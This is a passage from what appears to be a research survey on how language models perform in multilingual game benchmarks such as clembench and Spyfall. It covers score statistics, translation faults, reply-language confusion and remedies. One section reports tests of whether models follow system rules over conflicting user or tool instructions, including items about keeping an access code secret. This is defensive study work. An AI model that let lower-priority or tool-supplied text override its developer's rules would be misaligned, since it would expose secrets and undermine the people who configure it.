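Repeated runs would provide that estimate, but they don't remove all the uncertainty. A score also depends on which items are in the test. With *n* items and *k* runs of each, the variance of an average score is roughly:

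variance = (variation between items) / n + (variation between runs) / (n × k)

Suppose a model scores 50% on 20 Taboo words. If it has a 50% chance of success on every word, the score from a single run has a standard error of 11 percentage points, and averaging five runs reduces this to 5. If it always succeeds on the same ten words and always fails on the others, every run gives the same score, and only testing more words would show how well it plays Taboo in general.

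Using the same items in both languages makes a comparison more precise, because an item that is hard in both no longer adds noise. In an invented example, a model completes 320 of 400 episodes in English and 300 in Finnish, a gap of five points. Treated as unrelated samples, these figures give a 95% interval from −0.8 to 10.8 points, which includes no difference at all. Now suppose the items match, and the model completes 35 of them only in English and 15 only in Finnish. With *b* = 35, *c* = 15 and *n* = 400:

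- difference = (b − c) / n = 5 points
- standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = 1.75 points

The interval is now 1.6 to 8.4 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. This isn't possible with Taboo and Wordle in clembench because their words differ between languages, but it should be possible with the games that use pictures, maps or translated lists.

A clemscore's confidence interval has no such simple formula, but one can estimate it by resampling. This means drawing episodes at random from each game, with replacement, until there are as many as before, then recalculating the clemscore, and repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores is the interval. If the test has several runs of each item, they should stay together in the draw.

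More runs would have a moderate cost. Running all nine models in all 30 languages cost about $2,950, three quarters of which went to the two commercial models. Four more runs of the seven open-weight models would have added about $2,900, although each run took two to four days per model. Repeating only the suspicious games would be much cheaper.

Cheng and colleagues ran far more games, 800 for each pair of languages in each game. With that many, chance can shift the difference between the shares of wins and losses by at most about seven percentage points. To check the noise directly, they also had models play against themselves in a single language, where the difference should be close to zero. But all 800 games use the same translation, so if it gets a rule wrong, playing more games measures the effect of the error more precisely without removing it.

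### Reporting raw and corrected scores

A report should always include the raw scores. A corrected score should leave out the faulty game in every language and for every model, because filling in the expected result, as in the calculation above, assumes what the test is supposed to measure. The next table leaves out the faulty game for the two commercial models. Its figures are averages of the scores for each game, so they differ slightly from the clemscores.

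| Model | Language | All 14 games | Without Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | English | 91.9 | 91.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Spanish | 85.2 | 91.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Portuguese | 86.1 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | English | 84.6 | 83.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Spanish | 74.4 | 80.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Portuguese | 76.2 | 82.0 |

Claude still does slightly worse in Spanish than in English, but the gap shrinks from about ten points to three and a half.

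Researchers should set the rule for excluding a game before they see which models benefit, and list every exclusion with an example from the transcripts. The rule also has to apply to scores that look too good, because few people investigate good results, and a parser that accepts anything would produce a high completion rate.

Uncorrected faults in one game can affect a study's broader conclusions. Hakimov and colleagues argue that the amount of web text in a language doesn't fully determine performance, because models score higher in Serbian than in Spanish (55.8 against 54.5) with a seventieth of the text, and higher in Croatian than in Portuguese (56.9 against 54.5) with a tenth. If models had scored as well in Clean Up in Spanish and Portuguese as they did in Italian, the averages for both languages would be about four points higher, probably putting Spanish above Serbian and Portuguese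 above Croatian.

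## Rules in one language, conversation in another

However good the translation, researchers must still decide how much of a game to translate. Wibowo and colleagues kept the Spyfall rules in English, including the format instructions that follow the instruction to speak another language, and changed only the language of the material and the replies. Hakimov and colleagues translated everything. Neither approach can show which change causes a failure. The cause matters to developers because they can keep the rules in English but can't choose the language users write in.

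### Which language matters most?

*Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* varies the languages of the instructions, the content and the response separately. Its test, MTM-Bench, has 90 short tasks, each in all 27 combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese, so each model answers 2,430 prompts. In some tasks, a notice gives a room or deadline and later corrects it, and the model must return only the final value. In others, the model must describe such a change or give the real meaning of a sarcastic remark.

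A reply succeeds only if it has the right meaning, is in the right language and obeys the rules about form, such as using a single sentence or avoiding a banned word. The table shows the percentage of successful replies, averaged over 20 models and all languages in the other two roles.

| Role | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 74.4 | 75.5 | 73.7 |
| Content | 72.9 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
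| Response | 81.9 | 71.1 | 70.6 |

The response language has by far the largest effect, with a gap of 11.3 points between English and Chinese (95% interval 8.3 to 15.6). But this gap has little to do with rules about form. The next table shows the percentage-point difference between the best and worst languages on each of the three checks.

| Check | Instruction language | Content language | Response language |
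|---|---|---|---|
| Right meaning | 0.8 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| Right language | 4.3 | 3.9 | 10.5 |
| Rules about form | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Models followed the rules about form almost equally well in all three response languages. The instruction language mattered slightly more. Models followed the rules most often with Spanish instructions (89.8%), then English (87.5%) and Chinese (86.6%). Differences this small may come from the wording, especially since the research team had no native Spanish speaker and produced the Spanish versions with GPT-5.4 and Google Translate.

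The language check is strict. A Chinese reply may contain "327" but not "Room 327", because the model should have translated "Room". The researchers rescored 1,800 replies from the tasks about describing a change, which had English instructions and content, and allowed some leftover words. Success rose from 55.0% to 63.7% in Spanish but only from 52.5% to 52.7% in Chinese, and stayed at 90.3% in English. Strict scoring explains part of the gap between Spanish and English, but hardly any of the gap between Chinese and English.

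The size of the gap also depends partly on which model judges the replies. In two of the three kinds of task, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether replies had the right meaning. The response language had a larger effect than the content language, by 8.4 points with this judge and by 5.5 points with GPT-4.1.

When models had to return only the final value from a notice, their answers were mostly numbers and names, and they succeeded in 74.6% of Chinese cases and 74.3% of English ones. Response language may therefore have little effect in a game whose moves are coordinates or numbers, and a much larger effect in Taboo, where a player has to write a description.

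MTM-Bench also shows what happens when the languages don't match:

| Arrangement | Reply in the right language | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 97.5% | 82.9% |
| Only the instructions differ | 93.9% | 79.5% |
| Only the content differs | 91.3% | 74.6% |
| Only the response differs | 86.0% | 69.4% |
| All three different | 87.1% | 70.5% |

Clembench uses the first arrangement, and the non-English Spyfall games use the second. On these averages, a mismatch in the instructions more than doubles the share of replies in the wrong language, from 2.5% to 6.1%. MTM-Bench covers only three languages, all with plenty of training text, so the effect may differ for Indonesian or Egyptian Arabic. A game's prompt also includes its earlier turns, which might make the model more likely to reply in the right language.

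### Rules in English or in the user's language?

*IFMTBench* tests whether models can translate a text while following constraints, such as using a required term or preserving the structure of a JSON file. It gives the same instructions in seven languages without changing the source or target language of the translation. The scores below, out of 100, are for tasks with one constraint.

| Model | English | Chinese | Spanish | Korean |
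|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 | 92 | 93 | 91 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85 | 85 | 84 | 84 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 84 | 85 | 82 | 81 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 58 | 59 | 52 | 52 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 47 | 45 | 39 | 36 |

The instruction language made little difference to the larger models' scores. The smallest Qwen model's scores with English and Korean instructions differed by 11 points, more than a quarter of its average score. With several constraints at once, Gemini scored 84 or 85 in every instruction language, while the smallest Qwen model scored between 5 and 9.

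The 14 models with published figures averaged 78 with instructions in either English or Chinese, and 74 or 75 with instructions in the other five languages. Many of the models are Chinese, but that can't fully explain the high score for Chinese, because Google's Gemma models also did as well in Chinese as in English. The wording of the instructions might explain the gap. If the researchers, who work at the Chinese company Tencent, first wrote the instructions in Chinese or English, the versions in the other languages may be slightly less clear.

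Enomoto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Fair Comparison without Translationese*, tried to remove this problem. They listed what each instruction had to contain, had GPT-4 write it separately in each language, and asked native speakers to make it sound natural. Their test material wasn't translated from English either. For comparison, they included instructions translated from English with Bing. They tested three open-weight models from 2024, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, in up to seven languages.

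In one task, the model had to replace a word with a simpler synonym. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Instructions written in the target language | English instructions | Machine-translated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzume 8B (based on Llama 3) | 28.3 | 27.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 46.5 | 44.4 | 40.6 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 46.1 |

Instructions written in the target language worked better than English ones. If the researchers had tested only machine translations, they would have concluded the opposite. The Japanese machine translation left out a number that was in the English instructions, and scores in Japanese dropped sharply.

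English instructions did better in the reading task, where the model had to answer a question by copying words from a passage. They also led to fewer broken rules but more replies in the wrong language:

| Failure (% of replies) | Instructions | Suzume 8B | Qwen2 7B | Mistral Nemo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: words not in the passage | English | 45.6 | 37.5 | 27.3 |
| | Target language | 61.1 | 58.3 | 46.9 |
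| Reading: wrong language | English | 4.3 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| | Target language | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Synonym: reply too long | English | 20.0 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| | Target language | 23.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 |

The large gap in the first two rows may overstate the difference in rule-following. With instructions in the target language, the models more often replied that the passage did not contain the answer. Suzume did this 28 times with Japanese instructions and three times with English ones. Such a reply counts as a broken rule because its words are not in the passage, but the model may simply have failed to find the answer. A correct answer with a changed word ending would also count as a broken rule.

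Mixing languages within the instructions can also lower scores. When the models classified reviews using the English labels "good" and "bad", Suzume scored 87.7 with English instructions and 77.6 with instructions in the target language. Mistral Nemo had a similar gap, but Qwen2 had none. With labels in the target language, all three did slightly better when the instructions were also in that language. Mixing may affect the German poker game by Cheng and colleagues, in which German rules require English action words such as "[bet]". Newer models may handle the mixture better.

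A Spyfall experiment could separate the effect of the rules from that of the conversation by using the generic places in four arrangements:

| | Conversation in English | Conversation in Indonesian |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules in English** | Done | Done |
| **Rules in Indonesian** | Not done | Not done |

If a model leaks more often across the whole right-hand column, the language of the conversation is the more likely cause, whereas more leaks across the bottom row would point to the language of the rules. With about 430 games per arrangement, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the leak rate from 5% to 10%.

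### The reply language as a rule

Wibowo and colleagues used fastText, a program that identifies languages, to check whether players kept to the required language. The table gives the two most common languages it found in each model's output, with the percentage for each.

| Model | Indonesian games | Chinese games | Egyptian Arabic games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Indonesian 98.7, Malay 1.2 | Chinese 99.9, Japanese 0.1 | Standard Arabic 92.0, Egyptian 7.9 |
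| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Indonesian 98.5, Malay 1.0 | Chinese 99.9, Wu Chinese 0.1 | Standard Arabic 94.8, Egyptian 5.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Indonesian 98.8, Malay 0.9 | Chinese 99.5, English 0.2 | Standard Arabic 97.2, Egyptian 2.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | Indonesian 98.9, Malay 0.7 | Chinese 95.4, English 4.2 | Standard Arabic 96.8, Egyptian 2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Indonesian 98.6, Malay 0.6 | Chinese 99.9, English 0.1 | Standard Arabic 98.1, Egyptian 1.5 |
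| Llama 3.1 8B | Indonesian 96.6, Malay 2.3 | Chinese 89.2, English 8.0 | Standard Arabic 84.1, English 8.0 |

The figures for English are probably reliable because English uses a different script from Chinese and Arabic. Most of the output labeled Malay is probably Indonesian that fastText misidentified, because the two languages are so similar.

fastText identified at most 7.9% of any model's output in the Egyptian games as Egyptian Arabic, but the accuracy of this figure depends on how well fastText recognises the dialect. If fastText recognised only one Egyptian sentence in ten, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 7.9% would mean that 79% of its output was Egyptian.

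fastText may well be unreliable here. *DIVERS-Bench* (2025), a comparison of language detectors, reports that fastText was trained mostly on Wikipedia text, which is quite unlike players questioning each other in a game. Many short Arabic sentences are also acceptable in both varieties, so a detector can't always assign them to one.

Other detectors have similar trouble. *An Open Dataset and Model for Language Identification* (2023) lists scores of only 0.42 for Egyptian Arabic and 0.31 for Standard Arabic, while Afrikaans and Amharic score above 0.99. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), the detector GlotLID had zero accuracy on Gulf Arabic, even when the text was clearly colloquial. The researchers attribute this partly to a mismatch between GlotLID's labels and their own dialect categories. Some detectors also lack the necessary labels.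 *OpenLID-v3* (2026) reports that an earlier version of that detector merged certain varieties under a broader language label.

Even a program built only to separate Egyptian from Standard Arabic makes many errors. *Automatic Language Identification in Texts* (2018), a survey, describes a 2013 classifier that did this for online comments with up to 85.5% accuracy. Its error rate of at least 14.5% is larger than any of the Egyptian shares in the table.

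The general finding is probably still right. Wibowo and colleagues read some of the games and found that most models did use Standard Arabic. They also noticed that the Gemini models could write more Egyptian but stopped when other players used Standard Arabic. A player's dialect may therefore depend partly on how its opponents write.

Translation tests show the same tendency. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) tested 16 models on 16 dialects, using both human raters and automatic scores. Several models often wrote Standard Arabic even when the prompt asked for a dialect, although naming the dialect generally helped a lot. *AL-QASIDA* (2024), an earlier test, treats producing the requested dialect as a separate skill with its own score. For Spyfall, the best check would be to have Egyptian readers label a random sample of each model's replies as Egyptian,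 standard, mixed or impossible to tell. The last label would keep ambiguous sentences from counting as violations.

Language confusion is researchers' term for a model replying in a language other than the one the user wants. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) measures it with a 2024 benchmark that covers 15 languages and has two settings. In one, the whole prompt is in the target language, as in clembench. In the other, an English prompt asks for a reply in the target language, which is closer to Spyfall.

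A reply passes that benchmark only if every line is in the right language, so long replies fail more often, just as prompts with several constraints do. Scores also depend on how English words are treated. *TLPO* (2026), a study of how to reduce language confusion, scores its models twice, once ignoring English words and once counting them as errors. A Chinese answer containing "JSON" may pass under the first rule and fail under the second, so researchers should state which rule they used.

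Recent models mostly follow an explicit instruction about the reply language, but without one they often choose the wrong language. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and three open-weight models on prompts that mix Korean and English. Some were English questions with a few Korean words, for which native speakers expected an English answer. Others gave instructions in one language about a text in the other. For instance, a Korean request to summarise an English text normally calls for an answer in Korean, while a Korean request to edit that text calls for English.

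Depending on the model, 60.9% to 85.8% of replies to the simpler prompts were in the expected language, compared with 57.9% to 68.0% of replies to the other prompts. When the prompt named the language, all five models almost always replied in it.

In most of the errors, models replied in another language when they should have used English. GPT-5.1 replied in English to only 8.8% of English questions that contained some Chinese words. Models also tended to answer in the language of the prompt's last word. These errors differ from Llama's in Spyfall, where it lapsed into English even though the rules named the required language.

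Oh and colleagues judged each reply by the language of most of its sentences and were lenient about isolated foreign words. Even among replies that were correctly in Korean, an average of 5.4% contained a sentence in an unrelated third language.

Game rules should therefore say which language to reply in, even when the rest of the prompt is in that language. The engine should also record the language of each reply, because the completion rate does not show when a model switches to another language.

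### When instructions conflict

A developer may write rules in English for an application whose users write in Hindi, and a user's request may contradict those rules. Under the instruction hierarchy, the system message takes priority over the user's messages, which take priority over text that a tool returns, such as a web page. The language of an instruction should not affect its priority.

*Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* tests this with XIH-Bench, a set of 78,894 items in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese. Each of the two conflicting instructions can be in any of the six languages, which gives 36 combinations. The conflicts are over the format of a reply, which of two tasks to do, whether to grant access without the right code, and which character to play. The researchers tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025.

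Their main measure is the hierarchy compliance rate:

compliance rate = score with the conflict ÷ score without it × 100

Suppose a model uses the required format in 80 of 100 replies when there is no conflict, and in 60 of 100 when the user asks for a different format. Its compliance rate is 60 ÷ 80 = 75%. In Hindi, the same model uses the format in 50 of 100 replies without a conflict and 45 of 100 with one, so its rate is 90%. The conflict lowers the score less in Hindi, but the model still follows the rule less often there, so a report should include both scores as well as the rate.

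The next table compares English with the average of the other five languages. Higher figures are better in every column. A low figure in the "lower priority" columns means the model had trouble ignoring instructions it should have overridden.

| Model | English, higher priority | Other languages, higher priority | English, lower priority | Other languages, lower priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.1 | 97.3 | 97.1 | 97.1 |
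| GPT-5 mini | 91.9 | 87.4 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0 | 58.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.5 | 50.1 | 50.9 | 51.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36.5 | 35.1 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20.0 | 21.2 | 18.7 | 21.5 |

For GPT-5 mini, Claude and Llama, rules worked best in English. In four of the six models, lower-priority text was also hardest to override when it was in English. The exceptions were GPT-5, which had the most trouble overriding Hindi, and Llama, which had the most trouble overriding Chinese. The differences for GPT-5 were tiny, and its average stayed above 95% for every language in both positions, so the weaker models' sensitivity to language is not inevitable.

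Averaged over the three pairings of sources, compliance was 60.9% when an English instruction had priority over a Hindi one, and 50.6% when the Hindi instruction had priority. A developer who tests only English rules against Hindi requests would miss the case where compliance is lower.

English doesn't dominate in every model. Qwen3-30B followed high-priority instructions best in Chinese, and Mistral Small in German. In both models, instructions were also somewhat harder to override when written in languages the developer claims as particular strengths. The researchers suggest that specialising a model in a language gives instructions in that language extra influence. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it by training otherwise identical models on different languages.

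Compliance was higher when the two instructions were in different languages. This was true of 12 of the 13 models, with an average difference of 3.0 points. The average hides a large difference between sources:

| Conflict | Same language | Different languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message over tool output | 55.0 | 56.3 | 1.3 |
| System message over user | 43.9 | 45.4 | 1.6 |
| User over tool output | 55.7 | 62.0 | 6.2 |

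Most of the average benefit therefore comes from conflicts between a user and a tool. A change of language may help the model separate the user's request from the tool's text. The researchers suggest a similar explanation but say they have not tested it. The benefit is small when a user's request conflicts with a developer's rules, and writing those rules in a different language from the user's would be a poor substitute for a model that follows the higher-priority instructions.

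The access-code items come closest to testing whether a model can keep a secret. A reply fails if it grants access, reveals the code or repeats much of the system message. On these items, the six models in the table complied with high-priority rules most often when the rules were written in Hindi, averaging 54.0%, compared with 50.2% in English and 45.5% in French. The general advantage of English rules may therefore not apply to secrecy.

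## Why failures vary by language and how to reduce them

Cheng and colleagues had each model play against itself to measure how much language alone affects play. One copy might receive the game in German and the other in English, while the board, cards and legal moves stayed the same. The copies are equally capable, so a lasting advantage for one must come from the language or the translation.

### One model, two languages

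The eight languages were English, Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hebrew, Malay and Chinese. Besides tic-tac-toe and simplified poker, the games were:

- Nim, in which players remove objects from piles and whoever takes the last one wins
- SimpleTak, in which players try to connect two opposite edges of a board
- Colonel Blotto, in which both players divide 20 units among three fields and the larger force wins each field
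- a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players exchange messages and then cooperate with or betray each other

The three models, Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3-4B and Ministral 3 3B, are small open-weight models from 2025 and 2026. For each pair of languages, each language took each side in 400 games, because moving first can be an advantage. This came to 518,400 games in all. The win-loss margin of language A against language B is:

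margin(A, B) = (games A won − games A lost) / all games between A and B

If German wins 300 of 800 games against English, loses 420 and draws 80, its margin is −0.15. A language's mean margin is the average of its margins against the other seven languages. The language gap in a game is the difference between the highest and lowest mean margins, so it can be at most 2.

| Game | Gemma | Qwen | Ministral |
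|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 0.44 | 1.48 | 1.28 |
| Nim | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| SimpleTak | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Poker | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

All three models performed best in English on average, and Hebrew was among the weakest languages. Cheng and colleagues write that Colonel Blotto had the largest gap for every model, but Gemma's gap was slightly larger in tic-tac-toe.

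Results from the game Nim suggest that a model can describe a strategy in a language and still fail to apply it. The game starts with piles of 3, 4 and 5 objects. The winning strategy is to treat each pile as a sum of fours, twos and ones (3 = 2 + 1, 4 = 4, 5 = 4 + 1) and leave the opponent an even number of each. The starting piles contain two fours, one two and two ones, so the only winning first move is to take two objects from the pile of three. Gemma found this move at least 99% of the time in every language. Qwen found it 80.8% of the time in English, 24.6% in French and 4.0% in Hebrew. Qwen's French games mentioned the strategy about as often as its English ones, so its lower French score apparently came from errors in applying the strategy.

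Ministral rarely mentioned the strategy in its Arabic games. The prompt required players to reason in the language of the game, but in 3.7% of these games Ministral broke that rule and switched to a language written in Latin script. Those games contained 70% of the mentions of the strategy in its Arabic games. Switching languages apparently gave the model access to knowledge of the strategy that it already had.

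### Broken rules or weaker play?

In Nim, a player can lose after a bad but legal first move, or lose at once by making an invalid move and failing to correct it, so the margins mix ordinary defeats with forfeits. Cheng and colleagues give invalid-move rates by language only for poker. The table lists them beside rates for a purely strategic error, folding with a king when the opponent bets. The king is the highest card, so folding it is legal but never sensible. All figures are percentages.

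| Language | Gemma: invalid | Gemma: folds king | Qwen: invalid | Qwen: folds king | Ministral: invalid | Ministral: folds king |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 9.3 | 16.3 |
| Chinese | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 8.8 | 16.6 |
| Spanish | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 11.7 |
| French | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| German | 0.9 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 9.6 | 18.9 |
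| Hebrew | 1.2 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 20.9 | 23.7 |
| Arabic | 2.0 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 13.7 | 18.9 |
| Malay | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5.7 | 15.6 | 12.6 |

Qwen made the fewest invalid moves in Malay but played worse than in English, folding the king far more often. In Hebrew it did badly on both measures. Gemma broke the rules most often in English, though still rarely. Mistranslated action words can't explain these differences, because words such as "[fold]" stay in English in every version.

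Forfeits may account for much of Ministral's language gap in poker. If it makes four moves per game and is as likely to fail on the second attempt as on the first, it would fail twice in a row on 4.4% of its Hebrew moves (0.209²) and 0.9% of its English ones. It would therefore forfeit about 16% of Hebrew games and 3% of English games. Those forfeits alone would put Hebrew about 0.13 behind English, compared with a gap of 0.20 between the best and worst languages.

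The study by Cheng and colleagues probably understates how often small models break rules. They considered Apertus, whose developers disclose the languages in its training data, but left it out because its invalid moves made it hard to score.

Changing the language can also change how models play within the rules, without making their play better or worse. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) presented three negotiation games in English and several Indian languages, with the same rules in each. In a game about dividing money, players accepted fewer offers in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English, and negotiations took longer in all the Indian languages. Longer negotiations give players more chances to break the required format.

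### Training text and script

The most obvious explanation for language gaps is that models have seen less text in some languages. In the web collections that Hakimov and colleagues examined for their 30-language clembench study, English has about 35 trillion words, while Irish and Maltese have fewer than two billion each. The amount of text correlates strongly with the clemscores of the open-weight models (a Spearman coefficient of 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly), but hardly at all with those of the two commercial models (0.03 and 0.06).

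Hakimov and colleagues conclude that models can do equally well across languages, but not by training on public web text alone. GPT-5.4's score of 92.0 in Maltese supports the first claim. The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ranking of languages by GPT-5.4's scores may mostly reflect errors in the test. The model's eight lowest scores are in Romanian, Lithuanian, Arabic, Hungarian, Irish, Spanish, Portuguese and Slovenian, the eight languages where one of the test's games appears to be faulty.

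The correlation for open-weight models also does not show whether more text improves rule-following or only play, because the clemscore combines the two. English has by far the most text, but models complete slightly more games in German. Extra text may matter less for rule-following once a model has enough of it. Wealth is another possible influence, because richer countries produce more web text and may also attract more investment from developers.

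In the self-play experiment, the mean margins also rose with the amount of web text in each language (average correlation 0.79 over eight languages). Chinese fit the pattern poorly. It has about a twentieth as much web text as English, but Qwen and Ministral played almost as well in Chinese as in English, while Gemma was only average in Chinese. Developers choose their own mix of languages and have not published it for these models, so public web text is only a rough guide to what each model was trained on.

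Qwen3-8B's leaks in Chinese are also hard to explain with a simple training-data account. Wibowo and colleagues found that Qwen models, as spies, won more games about local places and foods in Chinese than in any other language. Training text may therefore have taught Qwen3-8B about Chinese food without making it less likely to leak. The leaks don't refute the account, though, because the local items may have caused them.

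Script may matter too. Malay has the least web text of the eight languages in the self-play experiment, but all three models played better and made fewer invalid poker moves in Malay than in Hebrew. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Malay benefits from sharing the Latin alphabet with English and other languages that have plenty of text. Malay may also benefit from being very close to Indonesian, which has much more text online. Comparing Malay with Hebrew cannot separate these two possible effects.

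In clembench, a language's script is a poor predictor of whether models complete their games. Models completed between 81% and 85% of episodes in Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian, which use Cyrillic, but between 67% and 75% in Irish, Maltese and Lithuanian, which use the Latin alphabet.

### Tokens and the reply limit

Maltese takes about twice as many tokens per word as English. Hakimov and colleagues regard this high "token fertility" as a symptom of scarce text, because developers fit their token vocabulary to the text they have. Two of their results support this view. Claude Opus 4.8 needs 92% more tokens for German text than the median model, yet German is its best language. Mistral-Large-3 completed 36.6% of its Maltese episodes, Nemotron-3-Ultra 72.3% and Apertus 28.9%, although all three split words in exactly the same way.

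Fertility could still cause broken formats indirectly, because most clembench games limit each reply to 500 tokens. If a player writes 200 words of explanation before its move, the limit would cut off a Maltese reply before the move appears, but not an English one.

This is only a hypothesis, since the published results do not count the replies that reached the limit. GPT-5.4 completed 99.8% of its Maltese episodes under the same limits, so the limits do not make the games unplayable, but they could still hurt a wordier model. Apertus completed fewer episodes in Irish than in English, yet its Irish run cost 15 times as much. Replies that run on until they hit the limit would explain this, but so would longer games.

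Models may also write more in some languages for reasons other than fertility. *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test in 43 languages, found that the length of a model's reasoning on the same questions varied by language. For a GPT model, the number of tokens in the question did not fully explain this variation. If reasoning counts towards a reply limit, a limit that is more than enough in English may be too low in other languages.

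Researchers could easily test the hypothesis by having the engine record whether each reply ended naturally or hit the limit, and by rerunning the Maltese games with a limit of 1,000 tokens. Without such a record, a truncated reply looks like any other format failure. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a study plan, lists truncation as one of several possible reasons for a short reply, along with a better tokeniser and a premature answer.

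### The language of reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning need not be in the language of the game. Cheng and colleagues tested the effect by keeping the game in a model's weak language and telling it to reason in a stronger one. They measured the result as the share of the gap recovered:

recovery = (new margin − weak margin) / (best margin − weak margin)

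German was Gemma's weakest language in tic-tac-toe, with a mean margin of −0.22, compared with +0.25 for English. When the rules were in German but Gemma reasoned in English, the margin rose to +0.20, recovering 0.42 of the 0.47 gap, or 89.4%. In SimpleTak, the recovery was 60.5%. Reasoning in Spanish recovered only 17.0% in tic-tac-toe and 11.6% in SimpleTak.

In poker, Chinese was the weakest language, and reasoning in French recovered 49.3% of the gap. The whole gap was only 0.05, so the gain was about 0.02, which could easily be chance. Because the experiment measured wins and losses, it also doesn't show whether English reasoning reduces invalid moves.

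In the main self-play experiment, models were told to reason in the language of the game. The gaps it found between languages may be larger than users would see when a model can choose which language to reason in.

In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025) studied the choices models make in three negotiation games. They ran 103 episodes per language in English, German and Italian, and compared models with and without reasoning. The table gives average clemscores.

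| Model | Reasoning | English | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Off | 62.5 | 57.1 | 63.5 |
| | On | 95.2 | 94.1 | 88.1 |
| Claude-4 | Off | 66.1 | 62.7 | 59.1 |
| | On | 87.9 | 86.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3-80B | Off | 19.4 | 16.4 | 21.3 |
| | On | 78.2 | 74.8 | 72.0 |

Reasoning helped these models in all three languages but did not consistently narrow the gaps between them. GPT-5's gap between English and German shrank, but a gap between English and Italian appeared. Reasoning does not help every model. A version of Llama 3.3 70B with added reasoning training scored 20.6 points lower than the ordinary version. These models are from 2024 and 2025. The combined scores again do not separate broken rules from poor play.

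The abstract of the negotiation study reports that reasoning improved GPT-5's performance by 31.4% and raised its cost by nearly 400%. In the results, however, performance rose by 31.4 points, from 61.1 to 92.5, which is an improvement of about 51%. The cost rose to almost four times its level without reasoning, an increase of nearly 300%.

In the German and Italian games, open-weight models reasoned in the language of the game only 6% and 3% of the time, and mostly used English instead. Their replies were in the right language 94% and 87% of the time. Claude-4 reasoned in the right language 84% of the time in both games. The 2025 abstract attributes this consistency to commercial models in general, but GPT-5's reasoning was hidden, and the published version (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to only one commercial model.

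A developer who wants an open-weight model to reason in English may therefore only need to avoid asking for another language. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) describes a more forceful method, which is to insert a phrase such as "Ok, let me think step by step", in the desired language, at the start of the model's reasoning. However, users who don't read English can't follow English reasoning.

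### Remedies for different failures

No remedy covers every kind of failure. The table summarises the expected effects of each one, based partly on experiments and partly on how the remedy works.

| Remedy | Unreadable reply | Illegal move | Wrong reply language | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with an error message | Usually fixes it | Often fixes it | Only if the engine checks the language | Only if a check stops the leak first |
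| Enforced format | Prevents it, unless the reply hits the limit | Only if the format lists the legal moves | No | No |
| Leak check before sending | No | No | No | Stops many named secrets, but few hints |
| Training in more languages | Probably helps | Probably helps | Probably helps | Uncertain |
| Stronger model | Large improvement | Large improvement | Large improvement, except for dialects | Fewer named secrets, but hints remain |

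The best figures on retries come from agents that operate computer programs. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026), a model that gave an invalid reply was shown that reply with a description of the error, and had up to three attempts in total. Of the decisions that began with an invalid reply, 98.7% ended with a valid one. A valid reply could still be a bad decision, and this percentage may be lower for a weak model reading an error message in Irish. The self-play experiment allowed a correction in every game but did not test how much this helped.

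The wording of an error message can affect whether a model repeats a failed action. *GPTNT* (2026) has models play a bomb-defusal game in real time, so the situation has changed by the time a model learns of its error. Messages such as "produce a valid action" made models repeat the old action instead of looking at the new situation. A neutral English message could become a command in translation and cause the same problem. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), a study of whether models repeat failed moves, leaves the failed move out of its main error message so that it doesn't appear in the prompt a second time. It also makes sense to leave the secret out of error messages about leaks.

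**Enforced formats.** Software can force a model to produce valid JSON by blocking every token that would break the format. This would have prevented most of the forfeits in Spyfall. But it wouldn't prevent leaks, because an answer that names Bika Ambon can still be valid JSON. Enforcing the format could even raise the leak rate, because fewer games would end early.

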